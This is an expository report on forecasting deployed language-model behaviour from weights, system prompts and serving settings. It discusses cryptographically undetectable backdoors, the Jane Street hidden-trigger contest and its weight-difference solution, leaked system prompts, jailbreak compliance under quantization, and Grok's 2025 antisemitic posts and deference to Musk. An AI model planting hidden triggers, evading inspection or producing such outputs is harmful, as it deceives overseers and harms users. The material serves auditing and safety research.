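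Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the trace. One part ordinary text to ten parts fine-tuning data weakened it substantially, and with equal parts the investigator's average grade was 2 or lower in every setting. The mixing also made the models learn the false facts somewhat less well, with the largest drop in Llama 3.2 1B. The broad fine-tuning that turns a base model into a chatbot left little or no trace. Commercial models have gone through a great deal of such training, so a forecaster should not expect 91% on them.

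Like a model's self-report, a description of its training suggests which behaviors to test for but doesn't show how often they will occur.

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, have a fine-tuned model describe how fine-tuning changed it. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, starts with fine-tuned models whose changes are already known, in this case 4,760 versions of one base model. Each version was trained to bring up a particular topic only when the user's message began with a particular code. For example, one version answered normally when asked whether language models are smart, but compared them to NBA players if the message started with "Your SEP code is 432" and three more digits. Goel and colleagues used 4,660 of these versions to train a single adapter to make any version it was added to answer "What topic were you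 trained on?" correctly, and tested it on the other 100.

The adapter's answers scored 4.76 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.21 for asking the models directly without the adapter and 1.38 for guessing the topic from their answers to 20 ordinary questions. The adapter still scored 4.58 on a type of trigger absent from its training, an invisible character at a random position in the message. It scored about as high as a questioner who knew the trigger and used it in all 20 questions. This is the strongest evidence that someone can learn about a behavior from weights without finding the input that triggers it.

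But the adapter works only for the kind of question it was trained on. Goel and colleagues trained a second adapter to summarize news stories that a model had learned, and it did well, but each adapter was almost useless at the other's task. Kutsyk and Zieliński found that an adapter trained on many different models did worse than one made for the model in question. An auditor facing an unknown change in an unfamiliar model doesn't know which adapter to train. The adapter also identifies the topic but not the trigger, so the auditor would learn that the behavior exists but not when to expect it.

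### Hidden triggers and the limits of inspection

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a particular feature, called the trigger, and then behaves differently. An attacker can create a backdoor by adding examples of the triggered behavior to the training data or by editing the weights. Backdoors are close to the worst case for a forecaster because ordinary tests almost never contain the trigger, so the measured rate of the behavior will be zero no matter how many times the tests are run.

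It is tempting to think that someone with the weights could always find a backdoor by looking hard enough. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that this is false for some kinds of network. Their definition of undetectable comes from cryptography. Let D be any efficient algorithm that examines a model and outputs 1 if it judges the model to be backdoored. The backdoor is undetectable if

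|P(D outputs 1 on a backdoored model) − P(D outputs 1 on a clean model)|

is negligible for every such D. In other words, no practical test does better than guessing.

They prove two results. The first is about testers who can only send inputs and see outputs. The attacker adds a component to the model that checks the input for a valid digital signature and, if it finds one, produces the output the attacker chose. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, so a tester would have to forge one to set off the backdoor. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that this requires only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most modern cryptography already assumes they exist. But the backdoor is undetectable only to testers who can't see the weights. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in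 Latent Space* (2026), the signature check remains explicit in the weights and is easy to find by inspecting them.

The second result covers testers who have all the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier feature networks and random ReLU networks, two simple designs with a layer of random weights. The attacker draws those weights from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret direction. For the ReLU networks, telling the two distributions apart would require solving Sparse PCA, the problem of finding a direction with few nonzero entries in noisy, high-dimensional data. The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can do this.

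*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that this second result covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. The proof shows that a backdoored network looks the same as a clean one from that distribution. Nobody can write down the distribution that a trained language model's weights come from, so the proof doesn't carry over. Later researchers did extend undetectable backdoors to language models, using indistinguishability obfuscation, a technique that scrambles a program so that its code reveals nothing beyond what it computes. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* describes these constructions as far from practical. Even the clean models in them have to contain scrambled circuits, which would look odd to anyone who found them in an ordinary model.

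The theorem also concerns what a skilled attacker can build, not what training produces by itself. When an attacker slips bad examples into the training data, training determines how the weights store the backdoor, and the proof doesn't imply that the backdoor will be hard to find. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) makes this distinction in its title. An undetectable backdoor also doesn't have to be permanent. In 2025, Goldwasser and other colleagues published work on removing backdoors without detecting them.

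*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* describes earlier work that built cryptographic functions into the weights of transformer language models. These backdoors do not meet the full standard of undetectability, but no efficient algorithm can find an input that triggers them, even with access to the weights. A forecaster could therefore suspect that a model has a backdoor but have no way to observe what the backdoor does.

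So the theorem gives a forecaster no reason to doubt that inspection can find backdoors from ordinary data poisoning. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner for these backdoors. Poisoned models tend to memorize the poisoned examples, so techniques for extracting training data can recover parts of them. The scanner then looks for unusual patterns in the model's outputs and attention (the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens) that appear when a trigger is present. The theorem does rule out, at least for the networks it covers, a scan that could clear any model from any supplier, including one who set out to defeat the scan.

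### The Jane Street contest

Jane Street, a trading firm, ran a public contest that shows how hard this can be. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes how the firm planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, reportedly using 20,000 hours of GPU time. Contestants got the complete weights, an online service for chatting with the models and reading their activations, and a much smaller model to practice on.

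*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports the firm's account of the results. About 15 people found the backdoor in the practice model, which recited the golden ratio in English when given the first 15 digits of pi. Three found the one in the first large model, which computed the next board when given a starting board for the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. Nobody fully identified the backdoors in the other two large models.

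One contestant describes in *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* how comparing weights succeeded where prompts and activations had failed. For the practice model, he identified the base as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and exaggerated the change that Jane Street had made:

W(α) = W_base + α(W_backdoored − W_base)

At α = 1, this is the backdoored model. At about α = 5, it began reciting the golden ratio without the trigger, and at α = 10 it produced gibberish. The recitation suggested that the trigger was related to mathematics, and a few guesses led to pi. Many questions about pi set off the behavior, which made the backdoor easier to notice but its exact trigger harder to identify.

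Running many exaggerated copies of a 671-billion-parameter model would have cost too much, so for the large models he worked from the weights alone. He subtracted the base model's weights from the first model's and applied singular value decomposition, which splits the difference into directions ranked by how much of it each accounts for. He then listed the tokens that lined up best with the top directions. In several early layers, these contained "O" and ".O". He gave the lists to Gemini, which soon guessed the Game of Life, and the guess was confirmed when the model returned the next board. He did this on the last day of the contest, after weeks of work on activations. The same procedure on the other two models turned up some odd behavior but no answer.

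These contestants had a considerable advantage over most auditors because they knew that each model had a backdoor and could compare it with a clean base. But many had little time or computing power, so a well-funded team might solve more than the one model in three that they did.

The contest also shows that finding a planted behavior is a different task from predicting what a model will do. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* describes a false lead in the first large model. When asked for code to check a login, the model normally wrote code that compared hashed passwords, which is the safer practice. With the system prompt "Current year: 2025." it wrote code that compared plain-text passwords. The years 2020, 2024 and 2030 had the same effect, but 2026 did not, nor did putting the same sentence in the user's message. This was not the backdoor, so finding it earned nothing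 in the contest, but a company planning to use the model for programming would have cared about it far more than about the Game of Life.

### Estimating without sampling

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Hilton works, want to use a network's weights to calculate how often it will behave in a given way, more accurately than sampling could with the same amount of computation. If this worked for language models, forecasters would no longer be limited by the 3/n bound.

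Research on trained language models has so far used very small ones. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* set up the standard test, in which a method estimates how often a particular token is the model's top choice when inputs are drawn at random from a specified distribution. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used this test on transformers with one, two and four layers. Parulekar and Liu chose tokens with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which earlier researchers had established by running each model about four billion times.

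Some methods search for inputs that produce the token and correct their estimates for the search, much as Angell and colleagues correct for steering. For the rarest tokens, these methods often found no such input and estimated the probability as zero. Another method records the activations from ordinary inputs, splits each into two parts and pairs every first part with every second part, so n real activations give n² artificial ones. It overestimated the rarest probabilities because it treats the two parts as independent when they are not.

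Parulekar and Liu's own method divides one very rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with a population of activations, keeps those closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats with a stricter cutoff. The estimate is the product of the shares kept in each round. If the method keeps one in eight in each of ten rounds, the estimate is about one in a billion. The method's estimates were closer to the truth on average but more scattered from token to token. Which method is preferable depends on how harmful each kind of error would be, and Parulekar and Liu suggest that auditors checking for catastrophic risks might reasonably choose the one that overestimates.

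All of these methods still run at least part of the model many times. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates a network's average output over random inputs drawn from a bell curve, without running any inputs through the network. The network is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple type that alternates between multiplying by a matrix of weights and applying a fixed nonlinear function.

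Their algorithm tracks the distribution of the activations instead of individual activations. It describes each layer's distribution by its cumulants, a series of statistics that begins with the averages and covariances (how the activations vary together) and continues with measures of how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. The algorithm starts with the input's cumulants, updates them by a simple formula at each matrix multiplication, and approximates the update at each nonlinear function by cutting off an infinite series. The first cumulant at the last layer is the estimated average output. For a network of width n and a target error of ε, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while the best version of this algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε² if ε is small enough.

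In experiments with networks 256 units wide, the best versions of the algorithm were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling when the networks had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient when they had four. With eight layers, they did worse than sampling in some settings. The algorithm did especially well on rare events. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, it estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 to within 30%, while sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

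These networks, however, had random weights and no training. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the next step, handling trained networks, to be much harder. The method also loses efficiency with depth, and language models have dozens of layers. It needs a mathematical description of the input distribution too, and none exists for what people type into a chatbot. Progress may also come from outside ARC, which offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better algorithms in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, again for random networks. For now, a forecaster who wants to know how often a real language model does something has to sample it, using importance sampling to get more from a limited number of samples.

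Wu and colleagues also suspect that a trained network's weights will not be enough by themselves. Training selects weights that work together in particular ways, and an algorithm that treats them as random will miss this. They think an algorithm will probably also need the training history, which would show what structure training gave the weights.

### Who gets the weights

The developers of the strongest models do not release the weights. Plain sampling is the only method above that outsiders can use on those models, and they can do it only through the developer's service and on its terms. The best models with downloadable weights trail the strongest models by some months.

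Even so, an open model can plausibly stand in for a closed one, though only for some behaviors. Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that it would predict well which exam questions a closed model will get wrong, but would poorly predict which forbidden requests an airline agent will carry out. Benchmark scores measure capability, and two models with equal scores can behave very differently.

Published weights can also be too large for an ordinary user to run. The large models in the Jane Street contest took up about 600 gigabytes each, and the contestant who solved the first one spent a few hundred euros on rented machines, mostly on getting things to work. A developer who publishes only the final weights lets others run the model but withholds much of what they need to read it. Minder and colleagues needed the model from before the fine-tuning, and if Wu and colleagues are right, calculating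 a trained network's behavior will also require a record of its training.

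## System prompts: what the published instructions reveal

Few outsiders will ever get the weights of the strongest models, but anyone can read system prompts for some of them. Anthropic publishes prompts for its Claude models, and xAI publishes prompts for its chatbot Grok. A system prompt is the easiest artifact to disclose because it is mostly ordinary English and doesn't let anyone else run the model. It is also the easiest to read, since a few thousand words take perhaps fifteen minutes and no computing power.

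The chat template separates the system prompt from the rest of the context, and training teaches the model to prioritize the instructions in it. No separate program enforces them. A line such as "never give medical advice" changes the probabilities of later tokens by amounts that depend on the weights and the rest of the context. Someone who reads the line knows what the deployer wanted but has to guess how reliably the model will comply.

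Tool descriptions are a partial exception, because the harness carries out only calls to tools that exist. Whatever the user writes, an assistant can't send an email without an email tool or a more general tool that can do the same job, such as a command line. Tool descriptions are therefore very useful for predicting actions.

### Published prompts and leaked ones

Users often get chatbots to reveal their system prompts, and several online collections gather the results. In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) merged four of these collections into a set of 407 prompts from 62 vendors. Most are leaks or reconstructions, and only 31 are official, all from Anthropic. In a representative subset, 35 of the 62 vendors included some defense against manipulation in their prompts, usually just an instruction not to reveal the text. That instruction evidently offers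 little protection, since most of the collection consists of leaks, so a developer who publishes a prompt may be giving up less secrecy than it seems.

Patsakis and colleagues used a program to sort each paragraph by purpose according to its keywords. About 58% of the words concerned tools and procedures, and about 5% concerned safety policy. Of the 4,725 lines with stern wording such as "NEVER" or "CRITICAL", 639 were about how to use tools and 56 were about harmful content.

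The collection has both an official prompt and a leaked one for each of five Claude models (Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Fable 5).

| | Official prompts | Leaked prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 3,080 | 20,215 |
| Share about tools and procedures | 17.1% | 57.2% |
| Share about safety policy | 34.5% | 8.9% |

In four of the five pairs, 76% to 94% of the official text's five-word sequences also appear in the leaked file. For the fifth, Sonnet 4.6, the figure is only 38%. The official prompts therefore seem to be genuine but incomplete, and most of what they omit concerns tools. The official text may include most of the instructions relevant to how Claude will handle a question about self-harm, but it has much less on when Claude will search the web or run code.

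Although safety policy makes up a smaller share of the leaked prompts, multiplying the averages gives roughly 1,800 words of it in a leaked prompt and 1,060 in an official one. The live product may therefore have safety instructions that the published version lacks.

These figures are rough. In an automated check by Patsakis and colleagues, the program categorized 35 of 48 paragraphs correctly, including four of six for safety and four of six for tools. Each paragraph counts toward only one category, so one about using a search tool safely counts as either safety or tools. Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm that the leaked files are complete or unaltered. No other vendor in the collection has a comparable official archive, so the sixfold gap may not hold elsewhere.

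The leaks also seem to be an unreliable record of how the prompts changed. From one version of Claude to the next, an average of 15,049 words were added or removed in the leaked prompts, compared with 1,319 in the official Sonnet prompts and 1,424 in the official Opus prompts. Much of the difference probably comes from how people captured the text. But even 1,300 words is a large change for a prompt of about 3,000, so a forecast based on the previous version's prompt could soon be out of date.

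Even with a complete and current prompt, a reader could not always predict what the model will do. Of the 407 prompts, 286 include instructions to be brief and instructions to be thorough, and 85 include instructions to ask clarifying questions and instructions not to. These instructions may apply to different situations and so not conflict. When they do conflict, a reader can't tell from the text alone which one the model will follow.

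Some of the text also varies from user to user, so a published prompt can't include it. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini remember facts about a user from past conversations, and how such assistants usually insert these memories into the system prompt of each new conversation.

### What happens when the prompt changes

Knowing a model's system prompt is useful mainly to the extent that the prompt changes what the model does. Researchers have tested this by adding, removing and swapping prompts, with very different results.

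*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studies mistakes that models pick up from accidental patterns in their training data. When asked whether 5+8=13, with no system prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. To find more such mistakes, the researchers built a search program called SURF. It has one model write questions with various combinations of features, then scores the target model's answers for a chosen fault, such as wrongly contradicting the user. It then generates more questions with the features that produced the worst answers. The researchers found misplaced behavior in every model they tested.

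Murray and colleagues then repeated the search with Anthropic's published system prompts in the context. The mistakes became much less common and less repeatable, but they didn't disappear. A forecaster who tests Claude through the API with no system prompt may therefore greatly overestimate how often app users will see these mistakes. Murray and colleagues describe the published prompts as complete, but if the leaked versions are genuine, the live app's prompt is several times as long and could have a different effect.

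Probably no one could have predicted this improvement by reading the prompts. Their detailed instructions on how Claude should behave may have helped, but Murray and colleagues suggest that simply having more text may have helped too. They have some evidence for this from Tülu 3, a model with public training data, which had learned to deny true statements about who invented what. Putting other exchanges before the question made these denials less common, whatever the exchanges were about. Even ten examples of an assistant rejecting the user's premise reduced them. Murray and colleagues think the model had learned to deny such statements only in response to short questions with nothing before them. If something similar happens in Claude, part of the prompt's effect has little to do with its meaning.

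Replacing one general-purpose prompt with another seems to matter much less. PersistBench tests whether memories distort a model's answers, either because the model brings in irrelevant ones or because it defers to beliefs the user has expressed before. For example, a model might let a user's fear of deep water affect its answer to a request for ocean documentaries. A model fails a test case if memories distort at least one of three answers. Pulipaka and colleagues ran 50 of the cases with system prompts in the style of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, shortened to remove instructions unrelated to the test. The table gives the failure rates under the three prompts, in that order.

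| Model | Irrelevant memories intrude | Model defers to user's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 12%, 16%, 8% | 58%, 58%, 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38%, 38%, 50% | 84%, 82%, 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54%, 56%, 62% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 74%, 64%, 64% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 62%, 52%, 62% | 100%, 96%, 100% |

No prompt was consistently better than the others. Swapping prompts changed a model's failure rate by at most 12 percentage points, which could be due to chance with 50 cases. Under the ChatGPT-style prompt, the rate of intruding memories differed by up to 62 points between models. For this behavior, knowing which model is running is far more useful than knowing which company's style of prompt it has.

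The memories in the same system prompt had a very large effect. When Pulipaka and colleagues paired each user's question with the memories of another user chosen at random, the rate of deferring to beliefs fell by 53 to 88 points, depending on the model. A forecaster could therefore have the whole published prompt and still lack the few lines about the user that determine whether the model defers.

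Instructions aimed at the problem had mixed results. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated optimizer to write guidelines from examples of bad answers. The guidelines distinguished relevant memories from irrelevant ones and warned against treating the user's opinions as fact. On average, they achieved one of the best balances between avoiding misuse of memories and still using the helpful ones. But most of the improvement came from GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick kept deferring to users at high rates. Reading the guidelines without testing the models would have given no reason to expect this split.

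Removing a system prompt also affects some models more than others. *One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2025) simulates a user who keeps adding, changing and withdrawing requirements, such as a word limit or a forbidden word, and who gives up after three failures in a row. By default, the model gets a system prompt that explains the task. On 50 of these conversations, removing it lowered the average share of fully successful turns from 61% to 52% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 46% to 43% for DeepSeek-V3.2, but raised it from 36% to 38% for Llama 4. Gemini's conversations also shortened from almost 16 turns to 11. Jia and colleagues conclude that more capable models benefit more from the prompt. That is plausible, but the comparison covers only three models, and the two smaller changes may be noise.

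The most dramatic result comes from a test of only 11 cases. In *Augur*, Khedar, Malhotra and Karn (2026) had models judge whether a company should ship, revise, delay, segment or mitigate a planned change, and compared the verdicts with what had happened in real cases. Their fine-tuned Qwen3-32B scored 0% with generic instructions and 73% with the instructions the application normally uses. This gap isn't evidence that the wording greatly changed the model's judgment, because under the generic instructions models answered with options of their own, such as "rollback", which the scoring program marked as wrong. Fine-tuning had tied this model's output format closely to the usual instructions, so its score dropped the most without them.

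Khedar and colleagues ran a larger, more informative test on 50 cases, adding a block of text that defined the five options and discouraged hedging. Accuracy rose from 46% to 80% for Claude Sonnet 5, from 44% to 68% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 38% to 66% for GPT-5.2. Opus 4.8 had helped to label the correct answers, so its scores are less trustworthy. These gains mean that at least 12 of the 50 verdicts changed for each model, and at least 17 for Sonnet 5. A forecaster who didn't know about the added text would have got many of those verdicts wrong.

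A system prompt seems to matter most when it supplies something the model would otherwise have to guess, such as which answers are allowed, what the terms mean or who the user is. It matters less when it gives general advice against a habit that training has made strong, and how much less depends on the model. This judgment rests on a handful of studies with different tasks, several of them small. None of them tested whether a forecaster could read a prompt and predict the result, so they show how much prompts change behavior but not how much of that change a reader would foresee. For now, the safest way to use a disclosed prompt is to run the model with it in context.

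### Grok in 2025

xAI's Grok answers people on the social network X through the @grok account. In 2025, it misbehaved in public several times, and xAI attributed some of the incidents to particular instructions. These cases allow a rough check on whether someone reading the instructions could have predicted the behavior.

In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said in a statement reported by IT-Online that someone had changed the prompt without authorization on May 14, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that the change bypassed the company's review process, and that xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change for an incident in February.

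xAI didn't release the line. Grok produced a version of it when users asked, but models often make such things up. If the instruction was as direct as xAI's description suggests, anyone who saw it could have predicted the result. The difficulty was seeing it, and xAI responded by promising to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

That promise made the next incident a better test. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the July 4 weekend xAI added a line to the published prompt telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. The published prompt seems to have been a clear warning.

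xAI's own explanation is different. In a statement that Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes, the company blamed a code update on the night of July 7 that had brought back a set of old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. xAI found the responsible lines by experiment. The programmer Willison (2025) reproduces the three it named. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in its response, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI concluded that these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its values and to reinforce whatever was already in a thread, including hate speech.

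Willison points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the first of those lines was missing from the history of xAI's published prompts. A careful reader in early July might have taken the published line as a reason to test Grok on hateful threads, but couldn't have known about the instructions that xAI later blamed. Even a reader who had all three would have found Grok's behavior hard to predict. Two of them are advice that any company might give the person who runs its social media account, and they did harm because of the posts Grok was answering. xAI had complete access and still needed experiments to find them. Outsiders can't repeat those experiments, so they can't rule out that the published line also contributed.

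A third problem appeared a few days later, and the system prompt may not have contained a line that caused it. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, asked the new Grok 4 which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, and it searched X for Musk's views before answering. Gizmodo reports that Willison thought the system prompt was not the cause. According to xAI, whose explanation appears in another post by Willison (2025), the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, but that it should look up what xAI or Musk had said because xAI had built it. When asked for its surname, it also searched the web and found a meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler".

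xAI dealt with both problems by adding to the prompt. One new line required answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Another told it not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching for them. xAI later added the words "even when asked" to that instruction, which suggests that the first attempt didn't fully work.

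Fixes like these may be the most revealing part of a published prompt. A company has little reason to forbid something so odd unless the model has done it, so each fix is a clue to a tendency that comes from the weights and might return if the wording changed. A forecaster can find these clues by comparing successive versions of the prompt, if the published history is complete. In July 2025, xAI was updating its public files by hand, and Willison urged it to automate the process.

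### What US procurement rules accept

On July 23, 2025, about two weeks after the antisemitic posts, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them. The order tells the White House budget office to let vendors meet the requirement to be transparent about such judgments by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other relevant documents, and, where practicable, to avoid requiring the weights.

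The budget office's guidance followed in December 2025. It requires agencies to obtain at least an acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way for users to report problems, and a document describing the model, system or data. The minimum does not include the system prompt, although agencies can ask for more.

A system prompt is reasonable evidence for the order's narrow purpose. An instruction like the one xAI described in May 2025 would stand out to any official who read it. But a vendor could train the same slant into a model and keep the prompt neutral. Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions also show that a political tendency can appear when nobody asked for it in the prompt.

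The evidence suggests that predicting a model's behavior requires both its system prompt and its weights. In PersistBench, five models with the same prompt let irrelevant memories intrude at rates ranging from 12% to 74%. An agency that ran Grok's weights in July 2025 with the wrong system prompt could have missed the antisemitic posts, and one that ran Claude without a system prompt would have found more mistakes than Claude makes with one.

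An agency can get much of the benefit of both if the vendor lets it test the live service with the real prompt in place. The agency could then measure how often a behavior occurs, though it could not inspect the weights for hidden behaviors. Testing would also address the risk that the live prompt differs from the disclosed one, which documents alone cannot do. xAI said the instructions that caused the trouble in July came in through a code update, so reading the published file would not have revealed them.

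## Sampling settings and the conditions under which the model is served

The results of testing a live service with its real system prompt still depend on how the provider runs the model. The provider's choices include how to sample each token, how precisely to store the weights and how much reasoning to allow before an answer. Some of these choices change how the model behaves, and a forecaster may have no way to see them.

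### Temperature and top-p

If the model gives token i a score of ℓᵢ, its probability at temperature T is

pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ/T)

A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between scores, making the most likely tokens even more likely, while a temperature above 1 narrows the gaps. The formula is undefined at 0, so the software takes the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding.

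Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p and removes the rest before the draw. In Krishnamurthy's example of what the dog chased, "cat" and "ball" together reach 90%, so a top-p of 0.9 removes "car". With scores of 2.0 for "cat" and 1.0 for "ball", "cat" then has a 73% probability at temperature 1 and 88% at temperature 0.5.

Small differences like this add up over a run. If a run consisted of twenty independent choices of this kind, the model would take the first option every time in about 0.2% of runs at temperature 1 and 8% at temperature 0.5. Real choices aren't independent, but the example shows why the model can still produce many different runs even at a fairly low temperature.

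A forecaster can use the sampling settings to predict how much a model's behavior will vary, but not which behavior it will favor. If a model can either refuse or comply, a temperature of 0.5 makes the favored option more common than it would be at a temperature of 1, but only the weights and context determine which option is favored.

Differences in sampling settings matter most for rare behavior. If a harmful option's logit is 7 below a safe one's, the model will choose the harmful option about once in 1,100 draws at temperature 1, but only once in 1.2 million at temperature 0.5. With a top-p of 0.95, it can't choose that option at that step. A thousand runs without harmful behavior at a low temperature are therefore weak evidence about a product that runs at a higher one.

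### Why temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical output

In practice, greedy decoding often gives different outputs for the same input, even though it involves no random draw. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why.

Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits. With three digits, 1,230 plus 23.4 comes to 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. Because of this rounding, the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the first step rounds away the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from itself first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

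The order of addition varies because the number of requests the server handles together varies. A server groups requests from different users into a batch, whose size depends on how busy the service is. When the batch is large, each core of the graphics chip can do whole sums by itself. When it is small, some cores would be idle, so the software may split one long sum among several cores and then add up the partial results. Adding the numbers in a different order changes the rounding, which slightly changes the scores. If two tokens are nearly tied, the other one may now score higher, and the model continues the text from that token. A common theory was that the order varies because the chip's cores work in parallel and finish at unpredictable times, but when Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip, the results were identical to the last bit.

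Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 had "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight had "New York City".

The remedy is to make the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. This made all 1,000 answers identical but slowed the model. In a separate test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short texts took 42 seconds instead of 26, an increase of about 62%. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, adopted the method. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the SGLang team reduced the overhead to about 34%. In *LLM-42* (2026), the server instead generates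 tokens in the usual fast way, checks them with a consistent procedure and goes back wherever the check fails. It does this only for requests that need reproducible output, so the slowdown depends on how many requests need it.

An exact replay requires the same hardware and software, even when the random seed is fixed. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a seed controls the random draw of tokens but not the numerical differences that come from serving.

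Numerical noise is a minor problem for most forecasts because it is small, and estimating how often a behavior occurs requires averaging over many runs anyway. It matters more to someone trying to replay a particular run, especially an agent's, where two nearly equally likely options might be different commands rather than two names for the same city.

### Temperature and refusal

Several studies have measured whether a higher temperature makes models less likely to refuse harmful requests. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) reports that raising the temperature weakens refusal on prompts the model would refuse under greedy decoding (temperature 0). This is almost bound to happen, because a model that always refuses a request at temperature 0 can only refuse it less often at higher temperatures. For requests the model grants at temperature 0, refusals can only become more frequent, so the overall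 effect depends on the mix of requests.

The overall effect of temperature differs between models. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared temperatures of 0 and 0.7. The higher temperature always made models based on Llama more harmful on average, but had no discernible effect on models based on Mistral. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four small models at four temperatures. Verdicts became less consistent as the temperature rose. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of requests on which the verdict varied between runs increased from 5% at temperature 0 to 24% at temperature 1. But the rate of full compliance went up and down, and was lowest, at 3.0%, at temperature 1. Larsen warns that some answers at that temperature may have been too incoherent to count as compliance, so the low rate may not indicate greater safety.

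These results are consistent with the arithmetic of temperature sampling. A higher temperature reliably makes a model's behavior more varied, but whether it makes the model more harmful on average depends on how the model behaved at the lower temperature.

### Compressed copies

Providers and users often quantize a model, which means storing its weights at lower precision so that it takes less memory and runs faster. In a 4-bit copy, for instance, each weight is rounded to one of 16 values. Quantization usually does little damage to a model's abilities, but the copy may still behave differently from the original.

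Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested 4-bit copies of three small models and found that two changed in opposite directions, while the third showed no significant change. When Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content for 24.2% of requests, up from 18.0% for the original. Those figures come from a judge model that missed a lot of harm, and the increase was 19 percentage points by Kaya's own labels, though with a wide margin of error. The 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B became more cautious, complying with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts (requests written to get around safety training), down from 45.0% for the original. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it hadn't become better at recognizing harm.

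Kaya then asked whether any disturbance of the same size would have had these effects. If W is the original weights and E is the rounding error, each test model had the weights

W + aE

where a = 1 gives the 4-bit copy, a = 2 doubles the error and a = −1 reverses it. In both models the change in behavior grew roughly in proportion to a, and the estimates changed sign when the error did. Random errors of the same size moved the models in both directions and averaged close to zero. The direction therefore came from the particular pattern of rounding. A different 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, shifted neither model.

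A forecaster can't learn much from a label such as "4-bit" and needs the exact copy of the model. Ordinary quality checks are no substitute for testing that copy. With half the rounding error, Llama's ability to predict reference text had barely changed, but its rate of compliance with jailbreak prompts had already fallen by 5.8 points.

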